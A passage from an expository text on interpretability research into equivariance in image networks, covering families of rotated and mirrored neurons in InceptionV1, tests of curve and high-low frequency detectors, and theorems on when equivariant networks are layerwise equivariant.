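7. Test images unlike those used in training. A symmetry that holds only near the training data may well be learned, but the claim should then say where it holds.

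## Finding families of transformed neurons and testing them

A CNN applies each neuron at every position in the image, so a search for learned families can focus on transformations that the architecture does not supply, such as rotation, reflection and changes of colour. Most of the detailed work covers the first five layers of InceptionV1 (conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b), which contain 1,056 neurons. Researchers first inspect neurons one at a time to guess which might be transformed copies of one another. They then test these guesses by transforming images and checking whether the neurons respond as expected.

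### From single neurons to a proposed family

The search starts by making a picture for each neuron with feature visualisation, which begins with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) point out in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that this establishes a causal link, since every change to the noise is there because it made the neuron fire more strongly. One picture could still miss a second function, so researchers also optimise several at once, with a diversity term that rewards differences between them. If every picture still shows a curve facing the same way, for example, the neuron probably has no other trigger of similar strength.

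Cameras don't produce such pictures, so the next step is to collect images from the training set that excite the neuron. Looking only at the images that excite it most can mislead, because the neuron may respond to something else at moderate levels. For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton divided the range from zero to each feature's maximum activation into ten equal intervals and sampled images from all of them. Even a well-chosen sample can suggest the wrong cause. For example, many of the images that most excite one of the ten curve detectors in mixed3b show clocks. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues calculated the contribution of each activation in the previous layer by multiplying it by its weight to the neuron, then visualised the result. The contributions came from the curves in the images.

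Neurons are candidates for a family if their pictures match after a rotation, a flip or a change of colour. Researchers usually group them by eye, though some have tried to automate this. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) describes a method that finds the main directions along which a layer's activations vary and visualises points along each. It reports that the method recovered the structure of an artificial set of Gabor filters, as well as the structure the researchers had expected in the first two layers of InceptionV1. The artificial set is the better check because its structure was known in advance.

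Whatever the method, the grouping should end in a prediction. Let $t_k(\theta)$ be the activation of neuron $k$ when a stimulus has orientation $\theta$, and let $\phi_k$ be the orientation at which the neuron responds most. If the neurons are rotated copies, their tuning curves all have one shape $t$, moved to different places:

$$t_k(\theta) = t(\theta - \phi_k).$$

Suppose ten neurons have preferred orientations spaced 36 degrees apart, and each responds with 10 at its preferred orientation, 6 at 36 degrees away and 0 further off. A curve at the first neuron's preferred orientation produces the responses (10, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6). Rotating the curve by 36 degrees should change them to (6, 10, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). If the second neuron's response peaks at only 7, some neuron still responds at every orientation, but the second is not a rotated copy of the first. Covering all orientations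 is therefore a weaker result than equivariance, and a report should show how closely the tuning curves match when shifted into alignment.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues call this test joint tuning. They list it as one of seven arguments that a neuron detects a particular feature, along with visualisations, dataset examples, synthetic stimuli and three arguments based on the weights.

### The families in InceptionV1

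Olah and colleagues describe families for several transformations. The high-low frequency detectors in the table respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture or a smooth area on the other.

| Transformation | Example detectors | Same detector again after |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Curves, high-low frequency, parting fur | 360° |
| Rotation | Lines, edges regardless of which side is dark | 180° |
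| Rotation | Hatched textures | 90° |
| Hue | One hue in the centre, the opposite hue around it | 360° of hue |
| Hue and rotation | One hue on one side, the opposite hue on the other | 180° of both together |
| Horizontal reflection | Dog snouts, S-curves, a human beside an animal | Two reflections |
| Scale | Circles | Never |

The last column determines the number of neurons in a complete family, which is the size of the group divided by the number of its transformations that leave the detector unchanged. With 16 rotations, a complete family has 16 curve detectors but only 8 line detectors, because a half turn leaves a line unchanged. It has 4 hatch detectors and one circle detector, which is invariant. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, recovered two of these symmetries automatically, finding that curve features repeat only after a full turn and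 a line feature repeats after half a turn.

The period also shows what information the network has discarded. Rotating an edge by 180 degrees swaps its dark and light sides. Many neurons in conv2d0 distinguish the two cases, but the "complex Gabor" neurons in conv2d1 respond to both, so their family repeats after 180 degrees. Similarly, high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a respond differently depending on which side has the fine texture, but many of the boundary detectors in mixed3b that receive their output respond in much the same way to either arrangement.

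Hue and rotation interact in the colour-contrast detectors. Take a detector for red on the left and cyan on the right. Turning the hue by 180 degrees around the colour wheel gives cyan on the left and red on the right, and so does turning the original detector by 180 degrees. If $(h, \theta)$ stands for the detector with hue $h$ on the side facing $\theta$, then

$$(h + 180°,\ \theta) = (h,\ \theta + 180°).$$

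Eight hues and eight orientations give 64 combinations but only 32 distinct detectors. Each detector appears twice, because turning both its hue and its orientation by 180 degrees leaves it unchanged. Someone who expected 64 would wrongly conclude that half the family was missing. The 32 detectors make up a complete family on this grid, but InceptionV1 may contain a different number of them. For detectors with one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it, eight hues give eight distinct units, because no rotation exchanges the centre with its surroundings. Olah and colleagues found units of this type up to the seventh or eighth layer.

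In the middle layers, rotated variants become less prominent and horizontally flipped pairs become common, probably because of the training images. Reflection can be hard to distinguish from rotation. A horizontal flip makes a simple right-facing arc face left, but so does a half turn, so a family of rotated curve detectors already contains all its mirror images and a pair of them cannot provide evidence of reflection. The mirror image of an S-curve is a Z-shape that no rotation turns back into an S, so a pair of S-curve detectors can provide that evidence. Dog-snout detectors can too, since a half turn would produce an upside-down dog.

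Scaled copies usually lie in different layers. Small circle detectors appear in mixed3a and large ones in mixed4a, where neurons can respond to a larger part of the image. Testing for equivariance to scale therefore requires recording several layers. Equivariance to scale can hold only over a limited range, because a circle can always grow beyond the largest detector. The loosest families include the dog heads with short and long snouts and, in a network trained on pictures of places, detectors for different camera perspectives.

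The families differ widely in size. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the neurons of the first five layers into groups. Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors make up most of conv2d0; *Distill*, a summary in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, puts their share at 85%. Line detectors make up about 25% of conv2d2. The fifteen high-low frequency detectors are in mixed3a, with four larger ones in mixed4a, and the ten curve detectors are in mixed3b.

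Such counts depend on which neurons the researcher chooses to include. Mixed3b has ten curve detectors but 30 curve-related features, all in one of the layer's four branches, according to Dynamically Typed's summary of *Branch Specialization* (2021). *Zoom In* excludes circles, spirals and S-curves from the curve detectors because those neurons use curves to detect something else. The *Overview* describes its groups as ad hoc and human-defined, and its researchers suspect that only some of them are "real". Most of the groups have not been given the tests later run on curve and high-low frequency detectors, so their sizes are best read as the results of careful sorting.

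### Testing the curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* contains the most thorough tests of any family. Cammarata and colleagues separate four claims: curves cause the neurons to fire, the neurons respond to a wide variety of curves, they have no other meaningful function, and together they cover all orientations. Only the last claim is about the family, but the others matter for it too, because a neuron with an additional function is not an exact copy of a neuron without one.

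Much of the evidence on how individual neurons behave comes from neuron 379. Its value before ReLU averages about −200 and is positive in only 11% of cases. Images that strongly excite the neuron contain curves like the one in its visualisation, while weak responses come from curves that are too flat or slightly off its preferred orientation. Values near zero mostly come from straight lines or images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees off that orientation. The most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees off.

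Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves. He drew a fixed number of images from each band of 100 activation units. The labels separated well by activation, and strong responses were highly selective for curves. But strong responses are very rare in the full dataset. If the label proportions in each band hold across ImageNet, most curves fall in the range where the neuron responded weakly or not at all. When the researchers weighted each activation level by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output.

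They attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Visualising the contributions partly supports this explanation, since it revealed subtle curves in many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. He had also begun to see afterimages of curves after looking at hundreds of them. Even so, 55% is modest support for the claim that the neuron has no other function. The labels also cover only one neuron, so we can't tell from them whether the other nine have the same exceptions, as equivariance would require.

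Cammarata and colleagues tested the whole family of ten curve detectors by rotating images that excite one of them and recording how all ten responded. The responses formed roughly Gaussian bumps, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started.

They do not give the width of these bumps in degrees, but the images sampled for neuron 379 allow a rough estimate. If its response falls to zero about 45 degrees on either side of the preferred orientation, the bump is about 90 degrees wide. Ten evenly spaced neurons would be 36 degrees apart, so a typical curve would excite two or three of them. This overlap explains why activation shifts gradually from one neuron to the next. The real spacing is uneven, so the number of neurons excited varies with orientation.

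Photographs are not labelled with the orientation and radius of their curves, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew curves by computer and varied both. The drawings activated neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. Neurons responded to a wider range of orientations for tight curves than for shallow ones, as expected, because a tighter curve contains more orientations. Changing the colour of a curve or filling it in made little difference.

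Sharp angles were a harder test, since a neuron that responded to any shape with the right orientation should respond to them as well. Each neuron responded when one arm of the angle lined up with the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the angle as a whole most resembled that curve. The response grew as the researchers rounded the angle into an arc. This is good evidence that the neurons respond to curvature and not just to the orientation of edges.

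The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or radius could move an activation by several standard deviations. If two neurons respond differently to a curve and its rotated version, the cause may be this sensitivity rather than a difference in what they detect, so a fair comparison has to average over many stimuli.

### Testing the high-low frequency detectors

High-low frequency detectors are a useful second case because researchers had not expected to find them. Schubert and colleagues identified them from visualisations and the images that excite them most. Many of those images show a sharp, textured object, such as the latticework of a microphone, in front of a blurred background. Others, such as those showing the text of a watermark, contain no object boundary, so the neurons do not simply detect the edges of objects.

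To test orientation, Schubert and colleagues generated images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then rotated the arrangement. They also varied the ratio between the two patterns' frequencies, partly to check that the result did not depend on one choice of pattern. Each of the fifteen neurons responded to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full 360 degrees. If their preferred orientations were evenly spaced, they would be 24 degrees apart. Schubert and colleagues show the tuning curves but, like Cammarata and colleagues, do not give the curves' widths in degrees.

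This evidence is weaker than the evidence for curves. The natural images come from the top of the activation range, so they would not reveal a second function at moderate levels, and no one labelled images blind. But Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors, covering all orientations, in each of three other image classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, at 29% to 33% of the network's depth. In a version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places, they report only some possible detectors, in three orientations.

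For both families, the weights also provide evidence of equivariance. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), for example, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues hand-built curve detectors that respond to drawn curves in approximately the same way as the learned ones.

### How inspection goes wrong

**Selecting tidy examples.** People who search through hundreds of neurons will find some that resemble one another, and they tend to publish the clearest. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they chose some example units for their clean weights and even spacing. Readers can judge such a selection only if they can see the neurons it left out. *Feature Visualization* has an appendix that shows every unit in nine layers of InceptionV1, and the *Overview* offers its full classification for download. Researchers who claim to have found a family should likewise report how many neurons they examined and how many they could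 not place.

Choosing the stimuli in advance also helps. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested an artificial network with 362 shapes that neurophysiologists had already used, so the shapes could not have been tailored to the network's units.

To check their judgement in another way, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 whose architecture forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. It learned counterparts of several families that they had identified by eye, including curve, boundary and parting-fur detectors. They count this as a successful prediction, and it does suggest that these families are not just a product of how people classify neurons. However, the network's accuracy was very poor because they had not tuned it, and they matched its features to InceptionV1's by eye. The experiment also can't show how exact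 the copies in InceptionV1 are.

A family of rotated neurons has a gap wherever no member responds strongly to a range of orientations. Gaps are easy to see on a radial tuning curve, which plots each neuron's response around a circle. Adding the "double curve" neurons to the curve detectors would help fill that family's two large gaps, but it would weaken the claim that the members are rotated copies of one another, because a double curve neuron has two preferred orientations and a curve detector has one. Gorton's sparse autoencoders split one double curve neuron mainly into two single-curve features, with a smaller double-curve feature, which suggests that the missing members may lie in combinations of neurons.

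A neuron can fit its family in most images and still do something extra. Schubert and colleagues present neuron 376 of mixed3b as one of four object boundary detectors, and Gorton later described it as preferring boundaries with fur on one side. The images that activate neuron 406 of mixed4a show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, although the neuron looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with two puzzling additional angles. Looking beyond the strongest examples reveals many such cases.

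An irregularity in a neuron's responses breaks equivariance only if the rest of its family does not share it. For example, the curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, responses that Cammarata and colleagues call echoes. If every detector in the family has the same echo, their tuning curves still match after a shift, and the family is as equivariant as one without echoes.

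Most rotations require interpolation, which can erase fine detail. In a row of fine stripes with brightness 0, 1, 0, 1, a new pixel halfway between two old ones gets 0.5, and if this happens all along the row, the stripes disappear. Rotating a photograph can therefore remove the fine texture that a high-low frequency detector requires, so the detector's response may fall even if the family is perfect. Redrawing the pattern at each angle avoids most of the problem.

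One sign of interpolation artefacts is a pattern that repeats every 90 degrees whichever neuron one measures. *RaCo* (2026), which introduces a system for finding matching points in two photographs, reports this pattern in several learned detectors and gives two causes: interpolation artefacts vanish at multiples of 90 degrees, and many of the detectors were trained on images rotated by those angles. The second cause is a real effect of training, so the two need to be distinguished.

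One can separate the effect of resampling from the effect of orientation by rotating an image 45 degrees twice and comparing the neuron's response with its response to a single 90-degree rotation. Both versions have the same orientation, so any difference in the response comes from resampling, provided that the image's corners don't affect it.

A square image turned by 45 degrees no longer fills its frame, and the empty corners create strong diagonal edges that excite edge and line detectors. Gorton therefore used activations only from within a circle, as does *GMR-Conv* (2025) when comparing activations across rotations. The largest circle inside a square covers 79% of its area, and the usable region is smaller still for neurons that respond to large parts of the image. Masking the activations is better than masking the image, because a circular mask on the image would add a large curved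 edge that would distort a test of curve detectors.

If researchers sort ten unrelated neurons by the angle at which each happens to respond most, the neurons will appear to take over from one another in order as the image turns, because the sorting produces that order. To avoid this, researchers can determine the order from one set of images and test it on another. They can also repeat the procedure with randomly chosen neurons from the same layer to see how good a match arises by chance. Finally, they can apply a transformation that should not change which detector is active, such as recolouring a curve. If the activity moves to another member of the family, the neurons respond to something other than orientation.

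### Families in newer vision models

Researchers now rarely look for families among single neurons, because many believe that networks spread features across several neurons. Recent evidence therefore mostly concerns directions in activation space. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors among the features of a vision transformer's second layer. The researchers repeated the radial tuning test from *Curve Detectors* and found that each feature responded consistently to curves at a particular angle, and that together the features covered all angles. They describe this as "a form of rotational equivariance". The result extends the curve family to an architecture very different from InceptionV1, but whether the features are close copies of one another depends on how well their tuning curves match.

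The same study found features that respond to particular rows, columns or patches of the image and together cover the whole grid. These features may not be equivariant to translations of the image, though they may look like a family of translated copies. If a feature responds to a position regardless of what the image shows there, shifting the picture will leave its activation unchanged.

*GMR-Conv* compares how rotating an image affects an early layer in a standard ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and in the paper's own rotation-equivariant design. The researchers rotated an image to 12 angles, rotated the layer's activations back, and compared them. The activations changed with the angle in the ResNet-18 and were more uniform in the equivariant design. This does not show that ordinary networks lack learned families of rotated neurons, because a fair test for those would have to reorder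 the neurons as well as rotate their grids back. The equivariant design also showed a strict pattern that repeats every 90 degrees, so such a pattern can appear even in a network built to treat rotations alike.

A broader test allows any linear combination of activations and does not require a family of transformed copies. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a learned transformation explained more than 97% of the variance that rotating the input caused in the activations of a CNN, an MLP and a vision transformer.

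## Checking whether the weights share the symmetry

Testing a network on rotated images can show equivariance only for the images tested. If the weights are also symmetric, equivariance in one layer leads to equivariance in the next for every image. The weights are symmetric when $W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$, where $T$ maps each neuron to its rotated counterpart and each grid of weights is rotated by the same angle as the image. Olah and colleagues sort the circuits they found in InceptionV1 by whether the transformation changes only the output neurons, only the input neurons, or both.

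### Building a family from invariant features

In the circuit behind the high-low frequency detectors, only the outputs form a family. The inputs are two combinations of neurons from the previous layer: a high-frequency factor that responds to fine texture and a low-frequency factor that responds to coarse texture, both regardless of the texture's orientation. Rotating the image moves their activations to new positions but doesn't change which factor responds. A detector's orientation therefore has to come from where in the window its weights are positive.

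Take a detector for fine texture on the left, and simplify its weights from the high-frequency factor to a 3 by 3 grid. A clockwise quarter turn gives the grid for the detector of fine texture at the top:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&0&0\\-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights from the low-frequency factor have the opposite signs. If the high-frequency factor has activation 2 down the left column and the low-frequency factor has activation 1 down the right column, the first detector receives 6 from the high-frequency factor and 3 from the low-frequency factor, for a total of 9. The second detector receives 0. Rotating the image a quarter turn clockwise swaps these totals.

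The real weights follow this pattern loosely. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that most of the weights into one of these neurons fall roughly into two groups, depending on which side of the window excites the neuron. Only quarter turns map a square grid exactly onto itself, so even in an ideal family the grids would match only approximately at other orientations.

The same type of circuit occurs with mirroring. In the units that respond to a human beside an animal, human detectors excite the unit on the human's side and inhibit it on the other, while mainly dog detectors do the reverse. Mirroring these weights gives the weights of the unit for the opposite arrangement.

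### Turning a family back into an invariant feature

InceptionV1 combines several green-purple colour-contrast detectors into centre-surround units, which respond to a green spot surrounded by purple or the reverse.

A green spot has purple outside every part of its border. To the right of the centre, the detector with purple on its right responds. Above the centre, the one with purple at the top responds, and so on. A centre-surround unit can add four such responses, each from a different position. If they are 5, 4, 3 and 4, the total is 16. A quarter turn of the image moves each response to the next position and the next detector, so the unit adds 4, 5, 4 and 3 and gets 16 again. Invariance requires equal weights. If the first weight were 0.5 instead of 1, the total would be 13.5 before the turn and 14 after it, and the unit would be only nearly invariant.

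Olah and colleagues point out that this weight pattern is the transpose of the one in the high-low circuit, with inputs and outputs exchanged. The same inputs can also produce different invariant features. A small circle detector combines early line detectors perpendicular to the radius, while a unit for diverging lines combines those along the radius.

The circuit for dog heads works the same way with only two orientations. Mirroring an image swaps the activations of the left-facing and right-facing head detectors. For a unit to respond equally to both, its grids of weights from the two detectors must therefore be mirror images of each other, and they are. This explains why the unit is insensitive to mirroring, but it does not show that the unit responds equally to a head seen from the front or from above, as its name, "pose-invariant", might suggest.

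### When both layers contain a family

If inputs and outputs both come in several orientations, each weight has to depend on the angle between its input and its output. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four early curve detectors and four later ones, with the detectors in each set spaced 90 degrees apart. An early detector excites the later detector of the same orientation and inhibits the one facing the opposite way. *Zoom In* shows that the connection between two curve detectors of the same orientation is a 5 by 5 grid of weights, with the strong positive weights arranged in a curve.

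To see how one might check such a circuit, suppose we add up the weights in each grid and get these invented numbers:

| To later ↓ / From early → | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 9 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| 90° | −2 | 8 | −1 | −6 |
| 180° | −4 | −3 | 10 | −2 |
| 270° | −3 | −5 | −2 | 9 |

If the circuit is equivariant, all four entries with the same relative angle should be equal. Their averages are 9 for equal orientations, −5 for opposite ones, and −2 for a quarter turn either way. Replacing each entry by its average gives the nearest exactly symmetric block:

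$$\begin{pmatrix}9&-2&-5&-2\\-2&9&-2&-5\\-5&-2&9&-2\\-2&-5&-2&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squares of these entries add up to 456, compared with 464 for the original block, so the symmetric part accounts for 98% of the total. The baseline for comparison is about 25%, the share expected for a block of random weights with mean zero, because averaging keeps 4 independent numbers out of 16. The sums also leave out where the weights sit in the window, so a full check would rotate the grids into alignment and average them position by position.

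The real example is one that Olah and colleagues chose for its tidiness. In an ideal family of ten, with members 36 degrees apart, no two would be 90 degrees apart, so the example can't represent the whole family.

The displayed weights are also an approximation of the ones the network uses. In this part of InceptionV1, a first step compresses the previous layer into a few channels, and a second step applies the 5 by 5 grid. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU between them. Ignoring the ReLU can hide a response. Suppose two intermediate channels compute $x$ and $-x$, and the next neuron adds them. The multiplied weight is zero, but with the ReLU in place the neuron computes $|x|$. Symmetry in the multiplied weights is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the circuit is symmetric.

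The weights between families of units that differ in hue also depend on how far apart the hues are. The earlier unit of the same hue excites a centre-surround unit, units of slightly different hues inhibit it, and units of very different hues have weights near zero. In another circuit, colour contrasts across a line excite the line detector and contrasts along the line inhibit it, whatever the two colours are. Rotating the image changes both layers of this circuit, but changing the image's hues changes only the inputs.

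### Rebuilding the curve circuit by hand

People who look for a pattern in a large table of weights may overlook whatever doesn't fit. One way to test the pattern is to build a circuit from it and see whether it works. *Curve Circuits* traces the curve detectors back through the earlier layers. Gabor filters feed rough line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, and these feed the curve detectors in mixed3b. At each stage, a neuron receives positive weights from detectors of simpler shapes that lie along the tangent of the shape it detects. Each stage contains rotated copies of approximately the same neuron.

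They then set the weights of a new network by hand, following these rules, without any training. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but rotational symmetry makes it much simpler to specify, because the rule for one orientation also gives the weights for the others. The artificial neurons approximately matched the learned ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, but worked less well with varied colours and textures.

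The rebuilt circuit shows that rotated copies of a simple rule are enough to detect curves in drawings. It is weaker evidence about how symmetric InceptionV1's own weights are, since two networks with different weights can respond alike to drawings. The reconstruction also leaves out part of what the learned weights do for colour and texture, and that part may not be as symmetric. Olah and colleagues found no sign of a second cause for the curve detectors' firing, but they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

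### Forcing half the neurons into rotated copies

The InceptionV1-like model shows which features form when the symmetry is built into the weights. Olah and colleagues forced half of its neurons to have 16 copies each and made the other half rotationally invariant. Its mixed3b layer contained the curve, boundary and parting-fur families, as well as counterparts of InceptionV1's "divot" detectors, which respond to sharp curves that stick out.

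The architecture guarantees that the model will contain copies, so the informative result is which features it copied. It could have copied other patterns instead.

These four families appeared despite the poor training, so the model's very poor accuracy limits conclusions about them less than conclusions about anything the model failed to learn. If a family from InceptionV1 is missing, the cause could be poor training, the forced split between rotating and invariant neurons, or a mistake in how people had grouped InceptionV1's neurons. The accuracy is also too poor to judge whether 16 copies of half the neurons is a good use of them.

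### Equivariant networks with asymmetric layers

All these examples start from individual circuits. We can instead start from the whole network and ask whether every layer must respect a symmetry that the output respects. A network is equivariant end to end if $f(g\,x) = g\,f(x)$ holds from input to output. It is layerwise equivariant if we can also choose an action on each hidden layer so that every layer satisfies the same equation.

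Bökman and Kahl give a simple example of a network that is symmetric as a whole but has a layer that is not. The network has two inputs and one hidden neuron, which depends only on the first input, and the weight from the hidden neuron to the output is zero. The output is always zero, so swapping the inputs doesn't change it. But the swap makes the hidden neuron depend on the second input instead of the first, and rescaling the neuron's value cannot reproduce that change. Setting the neuron's incoming weight to zero makes the layer symmetric without changing the output.

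Their other examples show that asymmetric layers can even be an advantage when a network has limited capacity. Suppose a network with one hidden ReLU neuron has to compute $|x|$, which is unchanged when $x$ changes sign. Layerwise equivariance forces the neuron's incoming weight to be zero, so the network always outputs zero. The asymmetric network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is right for all positive $x$, which halves the average error if positive and negative inputs are equally common. With two hidden neurons, a layerwise equivariant network can compute the function exactly, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Their other example uses images that show each feature in several orientations at once. They suggest elephant skin as a realistic case, because a photograph of an elephant often contains its texture in many orientations. The asymmetric network is not equivariant on all possible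 inputs in either example, so these examples only concern which network performs best on a task.

Bökman and Kahl also prove a positive result for networks of the form $f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$, where both matrices are square and invertible. Let $\rho_0$ and $\rho_2$ be the matrices by which a transformation acts on the input and the output. Equivariance means that

$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1\rho_0 x) = \rho_2 W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x).$$

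Writing $y = W_1 x$ and multiplying by $W_2^{-1}$ gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(A y) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y), \quad A = W_1\rho_0 W_1^{-1}, \quad B = W_2^{-1}\rho_2 W_2.$$

The lemma about matrices that pass through ReLU implies that $A$ and $B$ are the same permutation, up to positive rescaling. The hidden neurons therefore form a symmetric layer. The invertibility assumption is strong because it excludes dead neurons and layers that differ in width.

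Bökman and Kahl conjecture, but do not prove, that if mirrored images are as common as the originals in the training data, most trained CNNs are close to having the structure of a CNN with built-in mirror symmetry. In that structure, each filter has a mirrored partner or is itself symmetric. They build on an earlier conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most networks trained on the same data are near-duplicates once their neurons are reordered. When both orientations are equally common, training could just as easily have produced the same network with all its filters mirrored. By the earlier conjecture, reordering the mirrored network's channels should then bring it close to the original, which means that each original filter should approximately match the mirror image of another filter or of itself.

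To test it, they reordered the mirrored network to match the original, averaged the weights of the two, and measured how much accuracy the average lost. If the reordering pairs channels off, the average is exactly symmetric, just like the averaged 4 by 4 block. A small loss means that the network hardly relied on the asymmetric part of its weights. They trained about two dozen networks of each type on CIFAR-10, using a small CNN called VGG11. The invariance error here is the difference between the outputs for an image and its mirror image, relative to their size:

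| Training | Accuracy | Invariance error | Accuracy lost by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without mirrored images | 87.9% | 0.410 | 5.0% |
| With mirrored images | 90.1% | 0.282 | 4.0% |
| With mirrored images and a penalty for differing outputs | 89.2% | 0.063 | 0.2% |
| Symmetry built in | 89.9% | 0.000 | 0.1% |

The losses are relative to the original accuracy. Averaging two separately trained networks of the second type lost 5.1%, so the CIFAR-10 results with mirrored training images alone support the conjecture only modestly. The penalty had a much larger effect, which suggests that networks whose outputs are nearly symmetric tend to have nearly symmetric layers.

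Results on ImageNet were more favourable. Two versions of ResNet-50 trained with labels lost 4.4 and 2.9 percentage points of accuracy when their weights were averaged with those of their mirrored copies, compared with a reported loss of about 20 points when two separate networks are averaged. Four versions trained without labels lost 6 to 12 points, even though their training also used mirrored images. The method tests only mirroring, and a poor match between channels could exaggerate the loss.

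### The theorem for identifiable networks

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti et al., 2026) proves that layerwise equivariance does follow if the network's weights are identifiable. Different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden neurons together with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. If the activation function is tanh instead of ReLU, so does reversing the signs of all of a neuron's weights, since $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$. A network's weights are identifiable if changes of this kind are the only way to get the same function from the same architecture, and if only one such change leads from one set of weights to another.

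A network with two layers and no biases, $f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose it is exactly equivariant to $g$, which acts on the input and output by matrices. Replace $W_1$ with $W_1 g$ and $W_2$ with $g^{-1}W_2$. The new network computes $g^{-1}f(g\,x)$, which equals $f(x)$ by equivariance. Since the function is the same, identifiability means that the new weights differ from the old ones only by some permutation, perhaps with sign changes, of the hidden neurons. If we call it $k$, then

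$$W_1 g = k W_1 \quad\text{and}\quad g^{-1}W_2 = W_2 k^{-1}.$$

The first equation means that the first layer is equivariant. The second rearranges to $W_2 k = g W_2$, which means that the second layer is too. Applying $h$ and then $g$ gives $W_1 g h = k_g k_h W_1$, so the permutations compose as the transformations do and form a group action. In deeper networks, the same argument extends the action from one layer to the next.

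Dead neurons violate the assumption, so Shahverdi and colleagues weaken it to allow a smaller identifiable network with unused or duplicated neurons added. One of their examples has two hidden neurons, with incoming weights (1, 1) and (2, 3) and outgoing weights −2 and 0. The function, $-2\sigma(x_1 + x_2)$, is unchanged when the inputs swap, but the unused second neuron breaks the symmetry of the first layer. Setting that neuron's incoming weights to zero makes the theorem apply without changing the function. The result therefore concerns the part of a network that remains after its redundant neurons are removed.

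Whether the assumption holds depends on the activation function. Earlier proofs cover tanh and a broad family of S-shaped functions, among others. The question is open for deep ReLU networks. One obstacle is that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$, so a pair of neurons can pass a value through unchanged.

This obstacle can break layerwise equivariance even when the network as a whole is exactly equivariant. Suppose a network passes the pair of contrasts $(h, v)$ through four edge detectors, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$, then subtracts opposite detectors to recover $(h, v)$. The whole network is exactly equivariant to rotation of the pair by any angle. A 45-degree turn takes the hidden activations (1, 0, 0, 0) to about (0.7, 0.7, 0, 0), and (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0.7, 0.7, 0). An edge halfway between those two has activations (0.7,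 0.7, 0, 0) before the turn. A linear map that fits both cases would give (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0) after it, but the actual activations are (0, 1, 0, 0), so no linear action on this hidden layer matches the turn. Adding four detectors at the diagonals would fix this for 45 degrees, but no finite set of detectors would work for every angle.

Shahverdi and colleagues saw both kinds of behaviour in small four-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 with mirrored images and, in the second half of training, a penalty on asymmetric outputs. With tanh after the first layer, most of the 64 first-layer filters were symmetric or had a mirrored copy, sometimes with its sign reversed. These are the actions the theorem permits. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that satisfies the same identity, many filters had a negated copy that was not mirrored. Such pairs were especially common in a network trained to reproduce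 its input, where it is useful to pass values through unchanged. The researchers judged the filters by eye and, to make them distinct, set an unusually strong penalty on large weights, so the experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't measure how often it applies.

### What the theorem leaves open for trained networks

InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so the theorem doesn't currently explain its curve detectors. It also doesn't cover standard transformers, because identifiability is unproven for deep networks with ordinary softmax attention and the analysis excludes skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In a small network with an attention layer, Shahverdi and colleagues found two of eight attention heads that swapped roles when the image was mirrored, but this is a single qualitative example.

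Even where the theorem applies, families may not form. The theorem guarantees that each layer has some action but does not determine which one training will produce. A classifier whose filters are all mirror-symmetric satisfies the theorem, and so does one whose filters come in mirrored pairs.

A larger limitation in practice is that the proof requires exact equality on every possible input. Trained networks are only approximately equivariant, and researchers test them on a limited set of images. Two networks with almost the same outputs can have very different weights. Suppose the unused neuron in the example above had an outgoing weight of 0.001 instead of 0. However asymmetric its incoming weights were, the output would depart from symmetry by only about a thousandth of the neuron's activation. Yet a raw comparison of incoming weights would count this neuron as much as any other. Bökman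 and Kahl's averaging test partly avoids this problem because it measures how much accuracy drops when the asymmetry is removed, and a neuron that barely affects the output can contribute little to that drop.

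## Finding equivariant features that are spread across many neurons

A search for neurons that are rotated copies of each other can miss a family of rotated features even when the layer is exactly equivariant. This happens when the network represents each feature as a direction across many neurons, so no single neuron matches any of them.

### How superposition hides a family

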